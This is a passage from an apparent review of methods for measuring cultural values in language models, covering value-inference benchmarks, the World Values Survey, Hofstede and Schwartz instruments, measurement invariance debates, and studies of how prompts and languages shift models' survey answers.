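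Specificity also fails, because few values belong to a single country. A dish can have a country of origin, although even that label is awkward. Zhou, Karidi and colleagues (2024), in *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?*, built a food dataset from Wikidata and left out every dish with more than one country of origin to keep the cultures distinct. Applying that rule to values would leave almost nothing. Honesty and respect for parents don't come from any one country, and societies differ mainly in how much weight they give these values and what they think the values require. Some adults in India, the United States and France call divorce morally unacceptable, so the belief can't serve as a marker of any of those countries.

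An answer key made by majority vote is also unreliable for values. In India, 65% of adults believe divorce is unacceptable, but a panel of five randomly chosen adults would produce the opposite key about 24% of the time. A larger panel would fix this, but the views of the other 35% would still count as errors. BLEnD's more lenient rule, which accepts any answer that an annotator gave, would often accept both positions, in which case almost any answer would count as correct.

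Anthropologists designed cultural consensus theory for questions that have no known answer. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) describes the method. Researchers ask a group of people the same questions and calculate how closely each pair agrees. They then use eigendecomposition to extract the main shared pattern from these agreement scores, and base each person's competence score on how well they fit it. The consensus answer is an average of everyone's answers, weighted by competence.

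The weighting makes sense for questions like when people eat dinner, where someone who disagrees with all their neighbours is probably misinformed. It is harder to justify for attitudes to divorce, because an Indian who accepts divorce may still understand Indian opinion well. But the theory also measures how much of the variation the shared pattern explains, so it can indicate that a country has no single consensus. Pothugunta and Lalor applied it to World Values Survey questions in ten countries and found that models often misrepresented this structure. Some models produced no coherent consensus, and others made a society look far more uniform than it was.

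The other scores have no clear good or bad direction when the subject is a value. Condemning slavery in 499 texts out of 500 would score about as poorly for diversity as naming the same book in 499, but most people would consider it a good result. If a model took one position on divorce in French and another in Hindi, the low consensus could mean that it was adapting to its readers or that it had no stable position. Which of these is a fault depends on whether the researcher wants to test knowledge of values or stance.

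Finally, people often convey values without naming them. A mother might mention that her daughter turned down a job abroad "because her father isn't getting any younger". Most listeners would recognise what the family expects of its children, even though the remark contains no word like "duty" and no dish, garment or festival to extract.

### Inferring values from conversation

Liu, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?*, built a test called CQ-Bench around this kind of remark. They took statements from the World Values Survey and a related collection of opinion questions, and randomly assigned an attitude to each, such as "agree" for the statement that work is a duty towards society. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a casual conversation among four or five characters that expressed five of these values without stating them. Further checks removed values that were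 missing from the conversation and rewrote speeches that were too explicit.

A model reads the conversation and must identify the characters' attitude to a given statement, select the five values present from a list of 15, and then list the values without being given options. The researchers marked the first two tasks with the F1 score, which penalises both wrong choices and missed ones and has a maximum of 1. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.814 at selecting values, compared with 0.768 for three human participants. On attitudes, the humans scored 0.689 and R1 scored 0.635. Most of the difficulty was in distinguishing degrees, such as "not often" and "not at all often". When the researchers merged similar options, R1's score rose to 0.837. In the open-ended task, models were better at extracting political values than religious ones.

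CQ-Bench measures reading comprehension applied to values, not a model's own stance or its knowledge of what any particular society values. Because the characters' attitudes are random, neither their nationalities nor knowledge of survey results would help a model. A model would need this kind of comprehension to understand a user, but it could have it and still be wrong about what people in India value.

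In their quality checks, Liu and colleagues report 98.2% agreement between GPT-4o and human judges, but only for values that GPT-4o had already judged to be present. Across all cases, agreement on whether a value was present was more moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.658 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

When the assigned view went against prevailing norms, such as the view that children suffer if women go to work, some characters in the generated stories argued against it. GPT-4o-mini often kept the characters' original position when asked to correct these speeches, so the researchers used GPT-4o instead. This incidental observation did not come from a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the smaller model's usual positions affected its ability to portray other views.

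### Adding values to the list of topics

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CultureScope*, tried to cover values by greatly expanding the catalogue of cultural knowledge. (An unrelated method with almost the same name, by Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) in *Entangled in Representations*, examines models' internal representations.) Their scheme has 140 dimensions in three layers: institutional norms such as geography and festivals, patterns of behaviour, and core values and social structures. For each dimension, they searched selected websites and Google results, had GPT-4o extract statements about Chinese or Spanish-speaking culture, and generated about 11,000 questions per culture and language. Some questions ask for facts, some ask what a practice means, and some require the model to combine several facts. Others are misleading, to test whether the model notices a cultural bias.

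The scheme has separate results for values and beliefs, and models did not score especially poorly on them. Asked in English about Chinese culture, GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions on values and beliefs correctly, compared with 78% overall. These questions test knowledge of values, because each has a fixed answer about a named culture, but the answers come from how websites describe that culture. Human checkers confirmed that the questions agreed with their sources, but did not confirm that the sources agreed with public opinion. The Cultural Atlas is one of those sources, so the test is not fully independent of NormAd.

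Zhang and colleagues' opening example involves what a model recommends as well as what it knows about a culture. A health chatbot suggests a nursing home to a Chinese user with an elderly parent, and they count this as a failure to take account of filial piety. But a model could know that filial piety is important in China and still reasonably suggest a nursing home, since a particular user may want to hear about it. A test of knowledge cannot determine whether the chatbot should suggest it.

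Kumbale, Dixit and Dev (2026) relied less on fixed answers. They asked people in nine countries open-ended questions about their culture, worked out how important different parts of it were to each population, and compared those weights with the emphasis in models' writing. This method also tests something closer to knowledge of values than to stance, because the model is describing other people's priorities. The comparison can show that a model writes at length about festivals when local people care more about family, which a test of factual accuracy would miss.

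### Patterns across 170 countries

Another approach doesn't mark individual answers. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) argues for testing whether a system knows that cultures vary and can find out about and negotiate differences, as well as how many facts it knows. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, quantifies part of this idea.

For each of nine domains, including food, religion, currency and house numbers, the researchers asked a model the same question about 170 countries. They recorded the probability the model gave to every possible answer and used these probabilities to map which countries had similar answers. They summarised the map with two measures. Effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns in the map, so it would be one if every country had the same answers. The spectral gap ratio is higher when countries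 agree more overall. Religion, for example, should have few patterns and low overall agreement, because countries fall into a handful of separate blocks. Food should have many patterns but still show substantial overlap, because neighbouring countries share ingredients and staples.

MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, reports in its account of the study, *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), that all eight models classed food with currency, as if every national cuisine were unique. Larger models were not consistently better, and Llama-8B did better than the 70B version. All eight were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's largest systems.

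The human standard was a ranking by 80 people of how much they expected each domain to vary between countries, so it measured expected rather than actual variation. Those people also placed national dishes near the country-specific end, close to currency, so their ranking alone doesn't prove the models wrong about food. The stronger criticism is that the models found no shared structure among cuisines. In a separate experiment with 1,200 simulated conversations about recipes, Llama models that did well on the new measure also asked users better questions and recommended more suitable dishes, although human volunteers found the recipes repetitive.

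The study measures cultural knowledge, and even its questions about religion are not about what believers value. But its method might be easier to extend to values than entity matching, because it needs only a complete list of possible answers, which a survey scale provides. To test a model's knowledge of values, rather than its own stance, a researcher could ask it how people in each of 170 countries regard divorce, with answers from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable", and compare the resulting map with one made from survey data where that exists. Disagreement within a country would then be part of the data instead of an obstacle to writing an answer key.

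## Measuring values across human societies

Much of the survey data that researchers use to judge a model's knowledge of values comes from the World Values Survey, Geert Hofstede's studies of national culture, and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires on basic values. All three infer a society's values from the average answers of individuals, but they survey different groups of people and make different assumptions about the answers.

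### Three instruments

The World Values Survey (WVS) is a set of national surveys that share a questionnaire of about 250 questions. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey*, each national team seeks its own funding and interviews a representative sample face to face. Some teams draw full probability samples and may not replace people who refuse, while others fill quotas, according to the survey catalogue of the IHSN, an international network for survey data. The European Values Study asks many of the same questions, and researchers often merge the two. The joint data for 2017 to 2022 cover more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*.

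Hofstede analysed questionnaires from IBM employees. He reasoned that people with the same employer and similar training differ mainly in nationality, so any remaining differences must be cultural (van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen, 2016, *Clusters of cultures*). *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility* describes how he built his dimensions. For "uncertainty avoidance", he started with a question about how often employees felt nervous or tense at work, then looked for other questions whose answers correlated with it. He derived "individualism" and "masculinity" from 14 questions about work goals. Critics object that the questionnaire was designed to study opinions within one company, and that an IBM employee in India is not a typical Indian.

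Schwartz's theory distinguishes ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, and assumes that people everywhere recognise them but rank them differently. In his portrait questionnaire, respondents read a description of a person and rate how similar they are to that person on a six-point scale. *AI Psychometrics* quotes a typical item, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her". Because some people give high ratings to everything, researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their scores. For example, a 5 for security becomes 0.5 for someone whose average is 4.5 and 2 for someone whose average is 3.

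### From ten questions to two axes

The best-known summary of WVS data is the cultural map, which the survey's founder, Ronald Inglehart, developed with the political scientist Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Each depends on five items. The University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* gives the correlation between each item and its axis across 65 societies, where 1 would be a perfect match:

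| Axis | Answer at the traditional or survival end | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | God is very important in my life | 0.91 |
| Traditional | Children should learn obedience and faith more than independence and determination | 0.88 |
| Traditional | Abortion is never justifiable | 0.78 |
| Traditional | I am very proud of my nationality | 0.78 |
| Traditional | More respect for authority would be good | 0.72 |
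| Survival | Order and stable prices matter more than free speech and having a say | 0.86 |
| Survival | I am not very happy | 0.81 |
| Survival | Homosexuality is never justifiable | 0.78 |
| Survival | I have not signed a petition and never would | 0.77 |
| Survival | You can't be too careful with people | 0.56 |

Some of these aren't values in the ordinary sense. Happiness is a feeling, signing a petition is an act, and trust is a belief about how others behave. Divorce isn't on the list. Countries where more people say divorce is never justifiable tend to be traditional, but the correlation is only 0.54, so the traditional axis accounts for about 29% (0.54²) of the variation between countries in views on divorce.

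Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, recomputed the map from 393,536 survey responses so that they could place models on it. Their method has four steps:

1. They put the items on a common scale, since the question about God has ten options and the one about happiness has four. To do this, they subtract the overall mean from each answer and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the mean. If the mean were 7 and the standard deviation 3, an answer of 10 would become +1 and an answer of 4 would become −1.
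2. They apply principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most between people. Items that rise and fall together, such as religious faith and opposition to abortion, get large weights in the same sum. The analysis then finds another sum, uncorrelated with the one already found, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.
3. They rotate the two axes so that each item counts mainly towards one of them. This makes the axes easier to interpret without moving any respondent relative to the others.
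4. They calculate two scores for each respondent and rescale them with fixed formulas (1.81 × score + 0.38 for the survival axis). They then average the scores for each country in each survey year, and average those results across years.

Researchers can also use national averages, treating each country as a single case. The map's axes seem to summarize differences between countries much better than differences between individuals. They explain more than 70% of the variation between countries, according to a summary from KTH, a Swedish university, but only 39% of the variation between individuals in Tao and colleagues' data.

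Inglehart and Welzel (2005) argue in *Exploring the Unknown* that a country's position depends largely on its wealth and its history. On the survival axis, economic factors explained 76% of the differences between countries, and religious and colonial heritage added 3 points. On the traditional axis, economic factors explained 33%, and heritage added 43 points. As countries grow richer, they tend to become more secular and to place more weight on self-expression. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes this trend as an "emancipatory moral progression", a moral judgment that a reader could reject while accepting every country's position on the map.

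### Equal values, unequal answers

Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, divides an answer to a survey question into three parts:

answer = true attitude + country error + individual error

Individual errors, such as misreading a question, mostly cancel out in a large sample, but interviewing more people doesn't remove an error that shifts all of a country's answers in the same direction.

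Translation can cause such a shift. The natural German translation of "happy" is *glücklich*, which also means "lucky" and may suggest a stronger feeling. Germans might then report less happiness than equally contented British people.

Response styles are habits of answering that have little to do with the question. Sokolov imagines two countries where nearly everyone has the same favourable view of something, so both should average about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. If people in one country prefer extreme answers and people in the other avoid them, the first country's average will approach 4 and the second's will approach 3. Another style is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues cite a study that found more of it in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Researchers can detect acquiescence by including statements with opposite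 meanings, because a person who agrees with all of them probably isn't responding to the content.

Respondents also tend to judge themselves against the people around them. A Swede who goes to church every month may consider herself very religious, while an Egyptian who misses some of his daily prayers may consider himself lax. In 2002, the psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues called this the reference-group effect. Experts on both regions agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires did not show the difference. The difference became clearer when the researchers changed the group respondents compared themselves with. People from different cultural backgrounds also differed more when they lived in the same country, presumably because they then shared a standard.

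Social desirability is the wish to give a respectable answer. Someone who privately accepts homosexuality may not tell a stranger so in a country where it is a crime. The survey method may also affect answers. In the 2008 round of the European Values Study, most respondents answered an interviewer in person, but Swedes filled in a postal form and Finns answered online. Swedes and Finns could therefore appear more tolerant partly because they had more privacy.

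Drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups is known as the ecological fallacy, and it can mislead even when the group average is accurate. The American sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. US states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, yet immigrants were more likely than other residents to be illiterate, because they tended to settle in states where the native-born population was well educated. Similarly, India's 65% disapproval of divorce doesn't reveal what a particular Indian thinks, and a correlation between religion and national pride across countries doesn't prove that the more religious people within each country are prouder.

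### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question relates to the underlying construct in the same way in every group. To test it, researchers usually assume that a hidden attitude lies behind a set of questions and estimate how answers depend on it in each country:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude

The intercept is the typical answer of someone whose attitude is neutral (zero), and the loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

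- **Configural:** the same questions reflect the same attitudes in every country, though perhaps not equally strongly.
- **Metric:** the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare relationships, such as how strongly education goes with acceptance of divorce.
- **Scalar:** the intercepts are equal too, so researchers can compare averages.

Suppose people in countries A and B accept divorce equally, with an average attitude of +1, and answer on a scale from 1 to 10:

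| Highest level that holds | Average answer in A | Average answer in B |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 | 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 |
| Metric | 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 | 7 + 1 × 1 = 8 |
| Configural | 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 | 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 |

When only metric invariance holds, B seems two points more tolerant even though the attitudes are identical. In this example, the unequal loading distorts the comparison less than the unequal intercept does, which matches the simulations in *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups*.

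Van Vlimmeren and colleagues found a case in which even the configural pattern did not hold. In western Europe, people who agreed that everyone should decide for themselves whether to have children tended to hold other modern views about the family. In a group of 21 mostly former communist countries, people who agreed tended to hold traditional views instead, such as the belief that a man needs children to be fulfilled. This reversal remained after the researchers corrected for acquiescence, but it disappeared when they left out Turkey and Azerbaijan, so it depended on how they grouped the countries.

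Schwartz's values do better, but they also fall short of the scalar level. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* summarises studies of the short questionnaire in the European Social Survey. Researchers had to merge some of the ten values, leaving seven, which reached only the metric level.

### The dispute over the World Values Survey

In 2016, the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the map's two axes and two newer WVS indices and concluded that most were comparable only among a few rich Western societies. Sokolov points out that their invariance test compared only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and that three of those four each contained a single country.

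Sokolov then tested Welzel's index of emancipative values across all ten zones. The index, a successor to the self-expression axis, combines 12 items about personal autonomy, gender equality, people's voice in decisions, and choice. It failed even the configural test. Only the "choice" items, which ask whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable, were comparable across countries, according to a newer test that tolerates small differences in loadings and intercepts.

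Welzel and Inglehart had already replied to this kind of criticism in 2016. They argued that their indices describe societies, not personalities, and that the items need not correlate within a country. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, compares this to a measure of alcohol consumption, which can add up beer and wine even if beer drinkers seldom drink wine. On this view, an index should be judged by how well it predicts other things. Welzel and Inglehart reported that theirs explained 60% to 80% of the differences between about 100 countries in development, cultural legacy and the performance of institutions. In a reply that Rudnev published on his website (*Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, 2016), Welzel complained that tests of internal coherence lead scholars to reject measures that are this strongly related to other variables.

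*Non-Invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2021) also argues that a test may indicate non-invariance for statistical reasons, even when everyone understood the question the same way. If nearly everyone in a country rates the importance of God as 10, the answers hardly vary and can't correlate strongly with anything.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that methods designed for ordered answer categories can handle scores near the end of a scale. They also argued that external correlations can't establish comparability because they presuppose it. Sokolov had similarly argued that if the same country error affects two measures, they will correlate more strongly than the attitudes do. He found a negative correlation between countries' "choice" scores and their people's willingness to fight for their country,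 which weakened from −0.499 to −0.443 when he corrected the "choice" scores for measurement error. Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agreed that narrow use of invariance tests can mislead, but presented simulations and WVS data in which results that fitted the theory were still biased. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, stood by their position and offered a mathematical proof that closed scales produce non-invariance when averages differ.

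Bratt tested how much the dispute matters in practice, using answers to questions about trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries. Simple national averages were almost the same as scores that allowed for non-invariance, but the averages made the estimates look more precise than they were. This supports Welzel's side on simple comparisons, but only for trust, and in a survey limited mostly to Europe. The two kinds of score could also agree because they share an error. Bratt also shows that a measure can pass an invariance test without being equivalent across countries. The critics are right that good predictions don't prove comparability, but the corrections that Sokolov and Bratt report are small. Large gaps between countries are therefore more trustworthy than small ones, especially on the "choice" items.

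### National averages as answer keys

A national average is a reasonable answer key for a question about what people in a given country told interviewers in a given year. The year matters because opinions change, as Kenyan opinion on divorce did, yet Tao and colleagues average surveys from as far apart as 2005 and 2022. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) finds that countries' values have diverged over time, so old data may understate the current differences between them.

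The same average is a less reliable measure of what people value. In the example of countries A and B, a model that understood B's attitude perfectly might answer 6, and a researcher comparing this with the survey would mark it two points too low. To match the survey, the model would have to reproduce B's response style as well as its opinion of divorce.

A country's average answer can also be one that nobody gave. If half a country rates divorce 1 and the other half rates it 10, the mean is 5.5, which isn't an available answer. Comparing the model's prediction with the full distribution of answers avoids this problem. Positions on the cultural map lose even more information, since many combinations of ten answers produce the same two coordinates. A model could place a country correctly while overstating its religious faith and understating its national pride. It could also get close by knowing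 only that the country is rich and historically Protestant.

National averages are least suitable as a standard for a model's own stance, since majority support doesn't make a view correct. Welzel's defence of the indices also doesn't apply to models, because he validates a country's score by its links to that country's wealth and institutions, and a language model has neither. Researchers therefore need other evidence that a model's position on the map is meaningful.

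## Giving value surveys to language models

To place a language model among human societies, researchers give it questionnaires written for people. The procedure has four steps:

1. They choose survey items and rewrite them as prompts, with an instruction to reply only with a number or letter from the scale.
2. They may add a description of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or a person born and living in Jordan.
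3. They collect answers, either by asking repeatedly or by reading off the probability that the model gives to each option. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At zero, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer.
4. They compare the answers with national survey data, for instance by working out the model's position on the cultural map and measuring its distance from each country.

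A prompt that names a country, such as Jordan, mainly tests a model's knowledge of values there, while a prompt that describes no respondent tests the model's own stance. Without a description, however, some models switch between answering as a person and answering as a machine. In the preprint *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), GPT-4 rated the importance of leisure in its life as either 1 (very important) or 4 (not at all important), and its explanation for the 4 was that an AI doesn't need leisure. Asking the model to answer as "an average human being" avoids this problem but is ambiguous, because a model that took the phrase literally would estimate world opinion instead of taking a position. The best-known measurements of models' "default" positions use prompts like this, so they capture stance only approximately.

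### Close to Finland, far from Jordan

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The researchers put the questions to one of Anthropic's models and compared the probability it gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose that option. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, so it is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The model's default answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

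When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model's answers moved towards Russian opinion overall, but some were caricatures. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, roughly the same share as in the United States. With this prompt, the model gave that answer a probability of 73.9%. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen it.

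Tao and colleagues put the ten cultural-map items to five GPT models in English. All five leaned towards self-expression values and were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With no country named in the prompt, GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Naming a country reduced GPT-4o's average distance from that country from 2.42 to 1.57, but the distance fell for only 71% of countries. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell to 0.36 when it answered as a Jordanian, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43 when it answered as a Finn.

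The two cases suggest that a model can know a population's values without giving similar answers by default, and vice versa. GPT-4o described Jordanian opinion fairly well, although its default answers were very different. Its description may still contain errors on individual items. Its default answers resembled Finnish opinion, yet it described Finns badly. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) extended the experiment to open-weight models. Naming a country again only partly corrected the default answers, and some countries remained outliers even after software had searched for better prompts.

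### Measuring the noise

A model's position on the map would mean little if a small change in wording could move it far. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested this in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, using the same ten items and 12 models. Three models were commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The other nine were open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters, including four from China and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text.

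Each model answered every item under 30 prompts. These combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", with three tones. The standard tone was neutral, the friendly one invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the "combative" one told it to be direct. The researchers also repeated one fixed prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the element of chance in a model's output. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each pair of model and item:

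ratio = (seed spread + prompt spread) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. The seed spread comes from the ten repeats, the prompt spread from the 30 prompts, and the spread between models from the 12 models' average answers. For Yi-6B's answers about abortion, on a scale from 1 to 10, the ratio is (1.48 + 1.37) / 1.46 = 1.95, so the noise was almost twice the typical difference between models. Other pairs varied widely:

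| Model and item | Seed spread | Prompt spread | Spread between models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, importance of God | 2.26 | 3.74 | 1.90 | 3.16 |
| Yi-6B, abortion | 1.48 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, homosexuality | 0.00 | 1.23 | 2.16 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini, abortion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.46 | 0.00 |

The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 pairs with enough answers to calculate it, and above 2 for 14. Abortion was the least reliable item, with a median ratio of 1.38. The highest ratio, 5.56, was for AceGPT-7B on abortion, but it is based on only nine usable replies to 30 prompts. Large commercial models were not always more stable. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten items, and GPT-4o-mini's was above 1 on two.

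Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, about as far as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. Two models could not be placed on the map, which requires an answer to every item. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B refused the one on national pride. The missing answers aren't random, because developers train models to be careful with contentious subjects. The items on those subjects are among those that best distinguish societies.

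Despite this noise, all ten models with complete answers, including the four Chinese ones, were in the self-expression half of the map under the standard tone. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that this reflects the survey, as researchers have given it to models, more than what the models learned in training. Their data can't show whether this is right, because they asked every question in English.

### What the noise-to-signal ratio can detect

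Nguyen and Ahmad call the spread between models the "cultural signal", but it measures how much 12 models differ from one another, not how much countries differ. Suppose a model's answers to an item have a noise of 0.6, the models in the panel have a spread of 0.4, and national averages have a spread of 2. The ratio of noise to the spread between models is 1.5, so the item fails. The ratio of noise to the spread between countries is only 0.3, so a researcher could easily tell whether the model was closer to a very tolerant country or a very intolerant one. Adding similar models to the panel would also raise every model's ratio without making any model less stable. A high ratio therefore means that a researcher can't reliably tell a model from the others in the panel on that item. The researcher would have to divide by the spread between countries to find out whether the model's resemblance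 to a country is real.

The formula is also strict because adding two standard deviations overstates the combined noise if the two sources are independent. The usual formula for independent sources, √(1.48² + 1.37²), gives a combined noise of 2.02 for Yi-6B on abortion and a ratio of 1.38, which is still above 1. The ratio also describes a single answer. The average of answers to many prompts is steadier, which is why Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings, but averaging wouldn't remove the effect of tone if all the prompts had the same tone.

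A model with a low ratio can also give unstable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality under 25 of the 29 alternative prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad call these "sign flips", but they counted any change, and with a prompt spread of 1.23, many changes were probably only a point or two.

They call the ratio a "validity criterion" in their methods and later, more accurately, a check on reliability. A model can give the same answer every time without resembling any society. Qwen2.5-3B, one of their two most stable models, scored too high on the secular axis to fit on their chart.

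*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Its answers to Hofstede's questionnaire were almost perfectly repeatable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.997 out of a possible 1. The researchers gave JEV matched descriptions of Saudi and American respondents, then compared the difference between their scores with the published difference between the two countries. They used differences because each of Hofstede's scores includes an added constant, and nobody has published the constants for the reference countries. Without them, the distance between one model and one country can't be calculated, but the constants cancel out when two profiles are compared.

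If the published difference between Saudis and Americans is a vector 100 units long, JEV's vector in English extended 87 units in the same direction and 61 units perpendicular to it, so it ended √(13² + 61²), or about 62 units, from the correct point. JEV's largest error was to score Saudis as less long-term oriented than Americans, while Hofstede's scores have them slightly more so. JEV made this error consistently, so repeating the questions wouldn't have revealed it.

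### Order, format and prediction

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind survey studies of language models: that results are stable, that results on a few issues predict results on others, and that prompts can make a model represent a given culture.

To test stability, they gave five large models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, and either reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning, but the answers often shifted by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is one standard deviation of the differences between countries. Unlike Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio, this test compares the shifts with differences between people, and the result still counts against the surveys.

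They also tested the models' choices instead of their stated values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the applicants. The ratings changed when the researchers varied the scale, asked for reasons first, or told the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Some of these changes are substantive, since a career coach might reasonably read a letter differently from a hiring manager, and giving reasons is a different task from giving a number. Answers that change when the options are reversed are better evidence of instability, because the new order gives the model no reason to answer differently.

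To test whether answers on a few issues predict answers on others, they sorted 65 countries into groups using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then again using only some of them. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched those based on all six little better than chance. This held for both the human data and the answers models gave on behalf of countries, so it isn't specific to language models. A model that matches Finns on tolerance could easily differ from them on thrift or authority, just as another country could.

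Prompting also worked poorly. When the researchers told models to answer for one of 15 countries, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Prompts that software optimised on half the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap may come from comparing a model's single choices with national averages, since a typical Indian's answers might also look far from the Indian average.

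### Similar averages, different patterns

A person's answers to different questions are also correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested whether models reproduce such correlations. Libovický gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech, and calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, treating each repeated run of the questionnaire as a respondent. His "self-correlation distance" measures how far a model's correlations are from those found across human respondents.

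A Mistral model came closest to American averages when it reasoned before answering and picked its words partly at random. Its mean squared difference from those averages was 0.022, within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 between Western countries. When the same model always picked the most probable next word, the difference rose to 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. A researcher could therefore report that the model was typically Western or that it was unlike any of these countries, depending on this one setting.

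The setting with the best average answers did not reproduce the correlations between answers well. Its self-correlation distance from the American data was 1.62, compared with at most 0.95 between any two countries. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with one another than people's are, as if nearly every respondent held a complete set of matching opinions. In Converse's terms, the model had too much static constraint, which matters for using such surveys to study political ideology. But Libovický asked all the questions in a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier replies, which may have made its answers more consistent. Runs of one model are also only roughly equivalent to different people.

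### Naming a country or speaking its language

A developer who wants answers suited to Brazil could mention Brazil in the prompt or write the prompt in Portuguese. The published version of *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) compared these methods using ten models, 63 survey items and 11 languages, each paired with one country. Naming the culture improved the match with human answers more than changing the language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. With either method, the models remained closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

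The preprint gives correlations between the models' scores and people's scores across the countries, averaged over the ten models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' scores rose and fell from country to country exactly in step with people's:

| Hofstede dimension | Local language only | Local language, culture named | English, culture named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
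| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

On these dimensions, adding the local language made the match worse. With only 11 countries, small differences in the table mean little, but English gives a closer match in every row.

A model can put countries in the right order and still make them too alike, which a correlation wouldn't reveal. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, shows how much answers differ between countries. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, it was 0.59 for people and 0.29 for models that answered in English for a named culture. On abortion it was 0.45 for people and 0.18 for models. The models' answers shifted in the right direction, but too little. Other answers exaggerated cultural differences. When asked about an ideal job, Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described leading bicycle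 tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade".

Changing the language of the questions affects a model's answers, but often doesn't bring them closer to those of the people who speak that language. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) reports that models gave similar answers to different prompts in one language and notably different answers across languages. When Durmus and colleagues asked questions in Russian, the answers were still closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion. JEV reproduced 87% of the difference between Saudis and Americans in English, but only 62% in Arabic.

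Translation may explain some of this. The survey's English version uses the term "casual sex", but the official German version refers to frequently changing partners, and the Arabic one to sex outside marriage. A model that condemned the behaviour more strongly in Arabic might be answering a different question. Weaker command of a language may also hide what a model knows, as it did in *The Masked Advantage*. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté did not correct for models' general ability in each language, so their result can guide the choice of prompt but doesn't establish that models learned other societies' values mainly from English.

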